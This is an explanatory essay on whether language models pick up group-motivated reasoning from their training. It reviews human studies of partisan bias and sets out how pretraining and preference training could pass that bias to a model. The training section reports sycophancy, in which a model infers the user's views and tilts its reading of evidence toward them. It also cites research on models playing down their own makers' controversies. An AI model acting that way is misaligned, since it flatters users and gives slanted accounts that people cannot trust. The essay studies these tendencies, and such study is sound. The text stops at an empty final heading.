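# Do language models reproduce group-motivated reasoning without having group motives?

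## What is group-motivated reasoning, and how could a language model come to show it?

Group-motivated reasoning is the habit of judging evidence in whatever way suits one's own group, such as a party, church or nation. Psychologists and political scientists have studied it in people for decades, often in American partisans. More recently, researchers have looked for it in large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People have a reason for the habit, since they can lose friends by breaking with their group. A language model doesn't have that reason, but it learns to write by predicting text that people wrote, so it could pick up the habit from them.

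Suppose a city is deciding whether to ban private citizens from carrying concealed handguns, and two residents, one for the ban and one against, look at the same table. In 300 cities with a ban, crime then fell in 225 and rose in 75. In 120 cities without one, it fell in 100 and rose in 20. The supporter sees 225 against 75 and concludes that bans work. The opponent calculates the percentages and finds that crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and 83% of those without, so the table favours the opponent. If the "crime fell" and "crime rose" headings are swapped, the quick reading suits the opponent, who may well stop there, while the supporter finds a reason to calculate the percentages. Each resident has then found support for their own side in both tables and misread one of them.

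In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Kahan, Dawson and colleagues showed tables of this kind to 1,111 American adults. They chose numbers for which the common shortcuts would give the wrong answer, and they showed some participants the same numbers as results from a trial of a skin cream, a subject on which no political party has a position.

### Accuracy goals and directional goals

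*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. It distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants to reach a particular answer. Kunda argues that both kinds of goal work by influencing which memories, rules and methods a person uses. People with an accuracy goal favour the methods they think most appropriate, while people with a directional goal favour those most likely to lead to the conclusion they want.

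People with a directional goal still have to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they often give up the conclusion if they cannot find the evidence for it. But they search selectively without noticing, which leaves them with what Kunda, borrowing a phrase, calls an "illusion of objectivity". The resident who stops at 225 against 75 is not lying to anybody and just did not think to check.

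Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a directional goal, and it is group-motivated when the favoured conclusion is the one that suits the reasoner's group. Kahan calls one important variety identity-protective cognition, which means judging evidence so as to keep one's standing in a group defined by shared values. A directional goal can also be unrelated to a group, such as the wish to have been right all along. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) counts both kinds as directional, since in both people interpret information to fit something they favour, either their prior beliefs or their group's expectations. For most partisans, prior beliefs and group expectations coincide, which makes the two kinds of goal hard to tell apart.

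### Four things called bias

The word "bias" can refer to a pattern, an incentive, a motive or a function, and people arguing about language models easily confuse the four. A reasoner shows the pattern when the judgements of evidence in its answers line up with a group's interests. A social incentive is a reward or penalty from other people for what the reasoner says or believes, whether or not the reasoner is moved by it. A group motive is a state inside the reasoner that makes it pursue acceptance by a group, or that group's success, by whatever means suit the situation. The function of a trait is the past effect that explains why the trait exists, whether evolution, upbringing or a training process produced it.

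The pattern can appear without any incentive. A retired man might have read one newspaper all his life and talk politics with nobody. If the paper has always reported that handgun bans fail, a study that finds otherwise would look badly done to him. Nobody will reward him for thinking so, and he may want only the truth. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) make this point about climate opinion. A person who aims at accuracy but distrusts scientists can reach the same belief as someone defending a cherished view. To establish a directional goal, they argue, a researcher has to show that the person has the goal and that the person's handling of information serves it. According to Kunda, critics were already arguing in the 1970s that prior beliefs alone could explain every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning.

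A person can also have a social incentive to reach a conclusion without being motivated by it. Suppose a woman joins a shooting club whose members shun anyone who speaks up for a gun ban. She correctly reads a table of data as evidence for the ban, mentions it at the bar, and they shun her. The threat of being shunned gave her an incentive to misread the table, but it didn't influence her reading. In most people, such incentives do give rise to motives. *Socially adaptive belief* gives one account of how this happens, in which people form some beliefs because they unconsciously expect others to treat them better for holding them.

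A motive can also lack a function, though this is a stranger case. If a brain injury left someone craving approval, the craving would steer that person's reasoning as any other motive does, even though nothing had selected for it. McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, similarly distinguish false beliefs caused by a breakdown of the belief-forming system from those that arise when it works normally, some of which exist because they are useful.

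The reverse case, in which an opinion has a social function in its history but the person repeating it has no group motive, matters more for language models. Suppose a boy repeats his grandfather's opinion of handgun bans word for word, with no wish to please anybody. The opinion reached him because it once kept the family in good standing with the neighbours. *Thoughts for Sale* allows for this when it describes thoughts that become established because they are socially desirable, and lists imitation as one way this happens.

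### How developers make an assistant, and where loyalty could get in

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns text into probabilities for what comes next. In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous collection of books, websites and forum threads, and after each guess they adjust the numbers slightly to make the real continuation more likely. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. If the text begins "As a lifelong hunter, I looked at the new study on the handgun ban and", the best continuation is whatever lifelong hunters tend to write next. The model's guesses improve when its numbers capture who tends to believe what, so it can pick up human loyalties from the text without anyone labeling them. Savcisens (2025), in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, considers the training data the likely source of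 "us versus them" thinking in models.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with people, or now often other models, writing good replies to sample requests. Developers then train the model to imitate these replies. The writers' loyalties can influence the model here too, though this stage uses far less text than pretraining.

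Preference training comes next. Raters read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and developers fit a separate model, the reward model, to their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so a lead of one point corresponds to 73% of raters preferring A. The assistant then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards whatever scores well, usually with a brake that keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

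The "reward" here is only a number used to update the model. Human raters still supply a social incentive by the definition above, because their approval shapes what the model learns to write. That incentive acts during training, and the model receives no reward in an ordinary conversation, although a company may collect users' ratings for later training.

Suppose 73% of raters prefer the answer that reads the handgun table their own party's way. A reward model can't distinguish this preference from a judgment of quality, so it scores the partisan reading one point higher. If most of the raters belong to one party, training pushes the assistant towards that party's reading for every user. If they prefer whichever answer agrees with the person who asked, training pushes the assistant to infer who is asking and answer accordingly. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to shift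 towards the user's stated or presumed views. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) trace sycophancy partly to this stage of training. They expect it to produce an assistant that reinforces both liberal and conservative views, depending on what it is replying to.

Developers also use reinforcement learning on graded tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that a grader passed. For arithmetic or code, the grader can be a program with no political lean. The handgun table could be such a task, since it has one correct reading, and enough practice on similar tables ought to push a model towards that reading whichever political side the result favours. An essay on gun policy has no single correct answer, so the grader is often another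 language model working from written criteria, and any lean in that model or in the criteria can pass into the model being trained.

A prompt can lead a model to show group-motivated reasoning without further training. One sentence can give the model a persona (a character or social identity to adopt), mention the user's politics, or supply a party cue, meaning information about which party backs a proposal. It can also assign the model to a group that has nothing but a name. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, told models only that they belonged to "Group Blue" and that other participants were in Blue or Green. A prompt can only draw on what the model has already learned in training. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, describes partisan bias as a structural property of how models encode information about their users, which would make the effects of the prompt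 and the training hard to separate in practice.

Studies of group-motivated reasoning in language models have to settle which group is the model's own. Studies of people seldom face this question. The Republicans in Kahan's sample, for example, were Republicans before the experiment began. For a model, the candidates include the user's party, the persona's party, the colour in the prompt, AI systems in general and the company that built it, and these are not interchangeable. Soffer and colleagues point out that preference training rewards a model for agreeing with the user, but not for winning the approval of another participant in the conversation. Evidence of sycophancy is therefore poor evidence of loyalty to fellow agents, and vice versa.

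### Slant is something else

Many studies of political bias in models measure political slant, a consistent lean in a model's opinions, rather than group-motivated reasoning. They ask a model policy questions and place its answers on a political scale. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), for instance, scores models on proposals from Swiss popular votes. A model showing group-motivated reasoning would weigh the same evidence differently depending on which group stands to gain.

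A model that favours handgun bans with every user and in every persona has a slant. It might even misread a data table whenever the table counts against bans, but that would still be a fixed lean, or a strong prior belief, affecting how it reads evidence. If the misreading reverses when the prompt changes the persona from a Democrat to a Republican, the group is making the difference. Let J(e, g) be the model's judgement of evidence e when group g is at stake. Slant is the average of J, and group-dependence is the gap J(e, g₁) − J(e, g₂) with e held fixed. That gap can be wide even in a model whose average is neutral.

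*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) comes closer to measuring the gap. It estimates a partiality score for each AI company based on whether the company's models play down their own maker's controversies, so the score reflects a difference in treatment rather than a position on any issue. Pate and colleagues separate treatment from position in another way. They assume that models lean left, so they compare them with Democratic respondents, whereas the original studies split people by party. Whether cues about parties and accuracy affect models as they affect people is then a separate question.

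Even a clean gap in responses does not show a motive. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that in the standard human experiments, a party label changes other things along with the reader's motivation. For instance, the reader may infer something about the policy from the label. The problem is worse with personas, because an instruction to answer as a Republican is largely a request for what Republicans say, and a model that complies may only be following instructions.

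### Two rival predictions

If people distort evidence because doing so helps them gain social acceptance, then a reasoner with nothing to gain from acceptance should not show this bias. Wang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but they hold its premise, that language models have no stable political identity and no in-group or out-group loyalties of their own. Some of the hope that people place in models also fits this conclusion. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes the writer Dan Williams, who calls language models a "technocratising force" that moves influence back towards expert opinion. Williams is contrasting models with social media, however, and a model could pass on expert opinion for reasons unrelated to social incentives.

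The rival prediction is that a model learns the bias in training. Soffer and colleagues grant that a model has no group to belong to, no reputation to protect and nothing to lose by disagreeing with others. They suggest that it nonetheless learns from its training text to behave as people with those motives do. This is their interpretation, and their experiments did not test where the pattern comes from. Preference training could also produce the bias, because it rewards answers that people approve of.

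Both routes could contribute, but they predict different patterns. A pattern learned from the text should already be present in the base model and should follow group lines as people write about them. One learned from raters' approval should emerge or grow during preference training and should follow the user. Soffer and colleagues also guess that a statistical habit should be easier to override than an evolved drive. A left-leaning score on a policy questionnaire can't distinguish between the rival predictions, because a model can lean left and still read the handgun table the same way regardless of which side benefits.

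## Why would people reason in order to belong to a group?

The usual answer is that a false belief can benefit a person more than it harms them. Suppose the woman at the shooting club lives in a state with ten million voters that is about to vote on a handgun ban. (The numbers here are invented.) The right decision would be worth $1,000 to each voter, and her opinion has a one in ten million chance of settling the result, so being right about the ban is worth a hundredth of a cent to her. If she speaks up for the ban, there is a 5% chance that the club drops her. She would pay $2,000 to avoid that, so speaking up costs her $100 on average. That is a million times what being right is worth to her, so she does better by believing that bans fail, even if the evidence clearly favours the ban.

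That result would reverse only if the numbers were very different. In *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Williams points out that citizens have little influence over the things they form political beliefs about, so a biased belief usually does them almost no harm. Politics also gives people little direct feedback, which makes a convenient conclusion easy to defend. But if the same woman wonders whether her toddler can open the gun safe, a mistake could kill her child, and that risk outweighs any benefit of belonging to a club. The argument therefore predicts more bias about gun policy than about gun safes.

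The argument assumes that she is fairly selfish. The right decision would be worth $10 billion to the state, so a one in ten million chance of securing it is worth $1,000. If she values a stranger's dollar at more than ten cents of her own, she should want to get the question right whatever the club thinks. And if all ten million voters protect their friendships and the state therefore makes the wrong decision, each of them gives up $1,000 to avoid an expected loss of $100.

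### From saying to believing

So far, this explains why she would say that bans fail, but not why she would believe it. The club can't observe her beliefs, a problem that Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling* raises for the idea that beliefs signal membership. She could agree with everyone at the bar and then vote for the ban.

Some partisans probably do something like this. In 2017, Donald Trump's supporters were more likely than Hillary Clinton's supporters or non-voters to identify a photo of Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration crowd as Trump's. *The Partisan Brain* (Van Bavel and Pereira, 2018) uses this case to illustrate its theory of political belief, but accepts that some people may have seen the photos correctly and given the wrong answer anyway. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (Stein, Keuschnigg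 and van de Rijt, 2024) notes that paying people to be accurate has often reduced such biases considerably, which also suggests that some answers are insincere.

Still, believing the group's view is easier than pretending to, because a pretender has to keep their story consistent. People also tend to start believing what they argue for. Williams cites experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people a conclusion to argue for, and the participants' beliefs soon moved towards it, although they had no other stake in it. A club member who regularly defends the club's position may therefore come to believe it without deciding to.

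She doesn't have to calculate this consciously, either. Van Bavel and Pereira suggest how a person might acquire the unconscious expectations that *Socially adaptive belief* relies on. In their model, the brain gives each candidate belief a value based on the benefits it is likely to bring, and picks one. Once the person has adopted the belief, and perhaps voiced it, the brain registers the outcome and adjusts. A few cold receptions at the club could teach the woman to find studies in favour of bans unconvincing.

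### What the belief is supposed to do

Researchers who accept some version of this argument disagree about what the person gains. *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) describes this way of processing information as serving people's interest in holding beliefs that show loyalty to groups that matter to them. The people in that study who scored highest in cognitive reflection, a disposition to think past the first answer that comes to mind, were also the most likely to show the bias. This result makes more sense if people use their abilities to protect something they value than if the bias is simple carelessness. *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, 2017) concludes that supplying correct information is not enough, because people resist corrections to misinformation that affirms their identity. The remedy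 would have to separate the factual question from the question of which group a person supports.

Van Bavel and Pereira include more than loyalty. They write the value of holding an accurate belief as

V = w₁·Accuracy − Σ(w₂·Belonging + w₃·Epistemic + w₄·Existential + w₅·Status + w₆·System + w₇·Moral + …),

where each *w* is the weight that a person gives to a goal in a given situation. The "epistemic" goal here is a wish for certainty and order, and the "system" goal is a wish to see the existing social order as legitimate. When the goals in the bracket outweigh accuracy, the person sides with the party. If the party happens to be right, the person ends up with a true belief for the wrong reason, so a true belief is no proof that the person was aiming at the truth. For some groups, such as scientists or jurors, being accurate is part of the identity, and then the minus sign becomes a plus.

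Nobody has measured the weights in the formula, and its list of goals is open-ended, so a theorist could fit it to almost any result afterwards. Researchers can test it by changing one goal and holding the others constant. For example, the model implies that people deprived of company will hold more strongly to their party's beliefs unless they can find company elsewhere. *Updating the identity-based model of belief* (2024), by Van Bavel, Rathje and colleagues, keeps the conflict between identity and accuracy and adds the informational context in which people come to believe and share misinformation.

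Williams doubts that inner needs can fully explain group-motivated reasoning. Even if partisan beliefs make people feel that they belong, this doesn't explain why human minds work that way. Partisans also believe many upsetting things, such as exaggerated accounts of the dangers their opponents pose. On Williams's account, people who identify with a party come to share its interests and so want to advance its power and status, which makes them, without their noticing, something like its press secretaries.

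Williams draws on the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that people reason largely to justify themselves and persuade others. Denying what everybody can see doesn't persuade anyone, so this theory predicts that partisans will accept clear evidence and then look for the most favourable reading of it. Williams cites a study from the Iraq war that fits this prediction. Democratic and Republican voters came to agree on the number of American casualties and on the failure to find weapons of mass destruction, but they disagreed about whether the number was high or low and why nobody had found the weapons. Similarly, when an economy is so bad that everyone admits it, partisans argue about whom to blame.

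The badge and press-secretary accounts differ most over absurd beliefs. A belief works best as a badge if outsiders don't share it, so a bizarre one may work very well, whereas a press secretary needs claims that could persuade a stranger. The accounts also differ over the other side's arguments, which a press secretary ought to study in order to answer them. Some partisans avoid those arguments instead, and Williams concedes that this is hard to square with the press-secretary account and may be a form of signalling. Both accounts could be right about different people, or about the same person in different settings, such as a rally and a family dinner.

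### Groups with no history

Members of real parties have different prior beliefs, so psychologists who want to isolate the effect of membership invent groups. Henri Tajfel's *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970) describes a first experiment with 64 Bristol schoolboys aged fourteen and fifteen. The researchers asked them to estimate numbers of dots, then told each boy that he was an overestimator or an underestimator. Psychology Rocks' *Tajfel et al (1970)* explains that the researchers had assigned these labels at random. Each boy then divided points between pairs of other boys, knowing that the points would become money and that he could give none to himself. Age of the Sage's *discrimination between social groups study* describes a further experiment, in which researchers showed 48 boys a series of paintings and then assigned them at random to a "Klee group"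 or a "Kandinsky group".

The boys favoured their own group. Tajfel concluded that merely dividing people into groups is enough to set off discrimination, even with no history of hostility. But the result concerns how boys share out money, and a boy can favour his group without believing anything false about it. The result also doesn't entirely rule out self-interest. A boy who expected the others in his group to favour him might have thought it only fair to do the same.

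More recent experiments have applied the method to beliefs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) gave more than 600 Americans a sham personality test and then randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. The participants judged whether statements were true or false, including some that flattered one of the countries, such as the claim that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. The researchers measured how well people told true statements from false ones separately from how readily they accepted statements at all. Someone who knows more about Spain should accept more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, while someone who accepts statements more readily will accept more of both. Team membership changed the second measure, making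 people more ready to accept statements that suited their team and less ready to accept those that didn't.

Random assignment rules out the possibility that team members reasoned differently because they had read different newspapers. But it doesn't show that they wanted acceptance, because being matched to a team by a quiz put no friendships at stake. They may have been following a habit of siding with their group, formed in ordinary life, even though it brought them no benefit here. Or perhaps they were motivated by vanity, since someone just told that they belong with Spain may take praise of Spain as praise of themselves.

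*Novel Social Identities Shape Belief in True and False Information* comes closer to testing the wish to belong. It reports three experiments with 1,459 people in arbitrary groups. In the first, participants trusted members of their own group more than outsiders, and so were more likely to believe statements those members endorsed. The second repeated this and also made some participants feel left out. Exclusion lowered their belief only in statements endorsed by the other group. The third experiment suggested that social motives change how much more people trust insiders than outsiders.

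This is good evidence that a social need can influence belief, because the researchers changed the need while keeping the groups arbitrary. The direction of the effect is a little surprising. If the payoff argument is right, a lonely person should become more eager to agree with potential friends. Exclusion instead made people warier of outsiders, which looks more like protecting their own group than trying to gain acceptance.

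### When the party has taken a position

The best-known experiments with real parties test whether people follow their party or their principles. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen chose students with firm political views and strong feelings about welfare, and showed them a made-up newspaper report on a welfare proposal that was either generous or stringent. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, with full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition, for up to eight years. The stringent version paid $250 a month, covered only part of the family's medical insurance and ended permanently after a year and a half. Both versions were designed to be more extreme than almost any real welfare policy. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the proposal, and the other half read the reverse. The table gives average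 support among the 72 students in the analysis, from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Proposal | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, backed by Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent, backed by Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, backed by Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent, backed by Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals liked the stringent welfare policy if Democrats backed it, and conservatives liked the generous one if Republicans did. In a second study, 54 liberals could tell the policies apart when they weren't told where the parties stood, and preferred the generous one by 4.75 to 3.31. With party labels attached, they preferred the Democrats' stringent policy to the Republicans' generous one, by 5.00 to 3.20. Students who knew a lot about welfare followed the party as much as those who knew little.

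Cohen ran a third study to test whether the students had stopped reading once they saw the label. Conservatives saw both policies side by side, and those who also saw party labels reported reading just as closely as those who didn't. They also listed about as many thoughts and remembered about as many details (9.82 on average, against 10.14 without labels). They still switched to the generous policy when Republicans backed it.

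The students didn't think the party had swayed them. In the first study, they rated the influence of the proposal's details on their opinion at 5.71 out of 7, and the influence of what the typical Democrat or Republican believes at 3.25. But they expected other people, especially their opponents, to follow the party line. This fits Kunda's "illusion of objectivity" and suggests that asking people about their motives is a poor way to learn what those motives are.

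Whether the students wanted to belong is a separate question. In a smaller follow-up, 29 liberals sealed their answers in unmarked envelopes and dropped them in a box. Those who read that Democrats opposed the generous policy still rated it lower than those who saw no party information, at 4.07 compared with 5.20. Fellow Democrats couldn't have rewarded them for these anonymous ratings, so they weren't answering to please an audience, though a habit formed in front of audiences might well persist in private.

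Cohen explains the results mainly by a change in what the policy means to people. A Republican who hears that the party supports a job-training scheme will picture it as teaching useful skills, but would see the same scheme from Democrats as a handout. Cohen's fourth study supports this, since the party's position changed what people assumed about the policy and which values they saw in it. But these may be the kind of inferences from a party label that Tappin and colleagues warn about, which people can make with no motive beyond accuracy. If almost every House Democrat votes for a stingy welfare bill, a liberal might reasonably suspect that the newspaper has left something out. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) gives a similar, general account, in which people trust their own side because they infer that it is more likely to be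 right.

People rely less on party cues when they have clear information about the policy, Ryan McKay and a colleague found, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026). This could fit either explanation, since good information makes a cue less useful to someone seeking the truth and also makes a party's position harder to defend for someone trying to justify it. Encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference, which matches Cohen's finding with students who were already reading carefully. Results like these show why it is hard to reach a systematic understanding of when and how parties influence opinion, which Leeper and Slothuus (2014), in *Political Parties, Motivated Reasoning, and Public Opinion Formation*, said was still missing after more than fifty years of research.

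### Is it only a by-product?

Motivated reasoning may have no social purpose at all. The forum post *Why Motivated Reasoning?* disputes the common explanation that people evolved it because it helped them negotiate with others. Its first counterexample is someone playing the computer game Civilization at ten in the evening, who knows it's time for bed but reasons, with nobody to persuade, that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that half an hour won't matter. The second is someone who has plainly done something wrong and would gain most by apologising, but who instinctively makes excuses to other people and so makes things worse.

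The post suggests that motivated reasoning was harmful even to our ancestors and has survived as a side effect of something useful. On this account, humans have an old system that chooses whatever will feel good soon, and a much newer capacity for long-range planning. The old system manipulates the new one as it would anything else, by producing excuses until the plan changes, and evolution hasn't had time to fix this. One reply to the post argues that the flaw may be unavoidable in any brain that plans by searching for thoughts that seem good, because such a brain will sometimes discover that it can avoid an unpleasant possibility by not thinking about it.

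In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett argue that evolution favoured one kind of false belief for its own sake, positive illusions such as an inflated view of oneself. They don't extend that claim to every belief that helps people make friends.

The post makes a strong case against the idea that all motivated reasoning is social, but it does much less to weaken the payoff argument about groups, which requires only that social rewards influence some beliefs. Even if the brain simply looks for thoughts that feel good, it will often settle on the group's opinion, because most people feel good when they agree with friends and awful when they fall out with them. Another reply similarly describes a brain that learns which thoughts lead to reward, with approval as one reward among many. In the terms used earlier, the woman at the club could then have a group motive, a real wish to belong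 that biases how she reads the evidence, even if the bias itself has no evolutionary function.

The two views make different predictions. If the bias exists to win acceptance, it should be strongest where a belief has social consequences, and it should change when the audience changes. The woman should grow more open to the ban after she moves to a city where all her new friends support it. She should also drop the club's position once holding it loses her more friends than it keeps. If the bias is a by-product of looking for pleasant thoughts, it should appear just as readily in private matters like bedtime, and people should often cling to it when it hurts them socially, as they do when they refuse to apologise. The frightening things that partisans believe about their opponents are harder to explain on the by-product view. Its defenders could reply that being proved right about an enemy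 is pleasant in itself, but they would be adding that explanation after the fact.

The post grants that finding similar motivated reasoning in many other mammals would be much better evidence that it is adaptive, since evolution would have had far longer to remove it. But the reply about pleasant thoughts predicts the same finding, because it holds that other mammals plan in the same way and so have the same flaw. Evidence of self-deception in dogs, for example, would count against the post's own theory without showing that self-deception ever benefited dogs.

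## Does human partisan bias depend on a motive to belong?

Experiments can test what sustains partisan bias now, whatever first caused it. One method is to show people the same data but change which side it favours, to see whether politics affects how they read evidence. Another is to change what people gain by being right, for example by paying them for correct answers. If the bias comes from a wish to please the group, a good enough reason to be accurate should weaken it. If it comes from what people already believe, payment should make much less difference, because it doesn't give them new background knowledge.

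### The same numbers about two subjects

The handgun study by Kahan and colleagues used the first method. One version of its skin-cream table gave these results for an invented trial:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Most people read such a table with one of two shortcuts. One, as with the handgun table described earlier, is to compare 223 with 75 and ignore everyone who didn't use the cream. The other is to compare the 223 users who recovered with the 107 non-users who did. But there were 298 users and only 128 non-users, so users could easily outnumber non-users in both columns. More users than non-users also got worse, by 75 to 21, and someone who applied the same shortcut to that column would conclude that the cream does harm.

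Comparing proportions accounts for the different sizes of the groups. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 (74.8%) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 (83.6%) who did not use it. Users recovered at a lower rate, so the data count against the cream.

The study also presented the same numbers as results from cities with and without a handgun ban. Each of the two tables had a second version with the headings swapped, making four versions in total. Each participant saw one version and chose between two conclusions. Overall, 59% chose the wrong one, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing and makes sense if many of them used the shortcuts.

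Participants also took a test of numeracy, which covers both skill with numbers and the inclination to use that skill. Numeracy helped a lot in reading the skin-cream table, and politics made no meaningful difference. Among roughly the top tenth in numeracy, 75% read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57% did so with the handgun table.

When the table was about a handgun ban, people read it correctly more often if the correct answer suited their side. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare liberal Democrats with conservative Republicans at two levels of numeracy. Partisans whose side the data supported were more likely to read the table correctly than partisans on the other side, by 25 percentage points at the lower level (three correct answers on the numeracy test) and 45 points at the higher level (seven correct answers).

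The gap was wider at the higher level because numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer was welcome, raising the chance of a correct reading by 21 points for Republicans and 32 for Democrats. When the correct answer was unwelcome, the advantage was 3 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats, too small to distinguish from chance. Kahan and colleagues were testing the idea that people disagree about scientific evidence because they understand it poorly. If that were the whole explanation, the most numerate Democrats and Republicans should have disagreed least.

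### The gap and its growth

These results include two claims that are easily confused: that partisans read the table better when the correct answer suits their side, and that this gap grows with numeracy. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, observe that the second claim is now common among journalists, who enjoy the irony that intelligence makes people worse at politics. The evidence for it was fairly weak even in the original study, where the estimated growth was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16.

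Four early attempts to repeat the study reproduced its result, according to Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*. These included one by Kahan and a co-author with 1,596 people and one in Australia about climate change. However, *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* found a general bias but no increase in it with numeracy. That study had only 55 participants, few of them conservative. Kahan objected to calling it a failed replication, in emails reproduced in the blog post *Failure of failure to replicate*. Kahan was right on this point, because a study that small could easily miss a real effect.

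Later failures to replicate are harder to dismiss. Connor and colleagues recruited 746 people through a filter for British and Dutch participants, and replaced the handgun ban with a strict immigration policy meant to reduce radicalisation. The political gap appeared, though not by a large margin, with no sign that it grew with numeracy. They had planned for 1,600 people but ran short of money, so they might have missed modest growth. Unlike the original study, they also asked everyone to research the topic online for ten minutes first. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, avoided the problem of small samples, fixed its methods in advance, and did not find the growth either.

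The best evidence comes from *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), which covered five contentious issues and used a large, randomly selected sample of Americans. Participants read tables more accurately when the result agreed with their politics, even after the researchers controlled for prior beliefs. But more numerate participants were more accurate whether or not the result agreed with their politics.

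So the growth is probably small or absent in general, while the gap itself is much better established. But the gap doesn't appear on every partisan subject. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people were given similar tables, with scenarios about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. The differences between Democrats and Republicans were small and statistically insignificant in every scenario. Americans argued bitterly about these subjects during the pandemic, so partisan disagreement about a subject is evidently not enough to make people misread a table about it.

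### Expecting a result without wanting it

The main difficulty with the first method is that partisans differ in what they expect to find as well as in what they want to find. Researchers can randomly assign people to tables but not to parties, and Democrats come to the experiment having spent years reading different things from Republicans. This is the core of Tappin and colleagues' objection, and it applies even though Kahan and colleagues kept the numbers the same.

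It is reasonable for people to use their prior beliefs when deciding whether to work out the percentages in the table, even though those beliefs don't change what it shows (74.8% is less than 83.6% whatever anyone thinks about guns). Similarly, people check a thermometer that reads 30°C on a snowy morning, but not one that reads −2°C.

Suppose a supporter of the ban thinks there is an 80% chance that a study of it will show crime falling. Suppose also that a quick look at a table gives the right reading 70% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) If the quick look suggests that crime fell, the chance that the data really show a fall follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

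(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.90.

If the quick look suggests instead that crime rose, the chance that the data really show a rise is only

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.37.

The supporter therefore has a 10% chance of being wrong after a welcome first impression and a 63% chance after an unwelcome one. The same chances apply to an opponent with the opposite expectations, who welcomes the opposite result. Nobody has strong expectations about the skin cream, so the chance of error is 30% for everyone. If people work out the percentages whenever they see more than a 20% chance of error, they will do so for the skin cream and for unwelcome handgun results, but trust their first impression of welcome handgun results.

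Those are the people who go wrong in Kahan and colleagues' experiment, where the first impression is always false. The gap would also grow with numeracy, because working out the percentages helps only people who can do it correctly. So people who care only about the truth could produce the whole original pattern.

Expectations also affect which sources people trust. For example, the supporter and the opponent might both give a 50% chance that an unfamiliar research team is competent, where competent teams report the truth 90% of the time and incompetent ones 50%. If the team then reports that the ban raised crime, Bayes' rule implies that the supporter should think it 34% likely that the team is competent, and the opponent, who was 80% confident that bans raise crime, should think it 60% likely. When the same team publishes something about nuclear power, the opponent will be more ready to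 believe it than the supporter, even if neither has thought about nuclear power before. Over twenty years, updates like these could lead two honest people to trust quite different newspapers.

Some evidence suggests that expectations affect these experiments. In Kahan and colleagues' data, people with average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to read the handgun table correctly when it showed crime rising. The researchers had not predicted this, and they suggest that many people of all political views expected a ban to fail. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 adults and found motivated numeracy when they classified people by prior attitude, but not when they classified them by political identity. An attitude can include a wish as well as an expectation, so this doesn't rule out a motive, but it does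 suggest that party membership wasn't the cause. Yu and Opfer also found that accuracy was 75% higher when they showed the data on number lines instead of in a table, whether or not the data suited the reader, so much of the error seems to come from the table being hard to read.

The best reply is that the gap in Stagnaro and colleagues' study remained after they adjusted for prior beliefs. This is evidence for a motive, but it is weaker than it might seem, because survey questions measure beliefs imprecisely, and any difference they miss will look like an effect of politics. On the other hand, as Glüer-Pagin and Spectre explain, Kahan thinks that a wish to hold the group's beliefs can cause both a person's prior belief and their reading of the new evidence. If so, adjusting for prior beliefs would remove some of the motive's effect.

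### Choosing when to calculate

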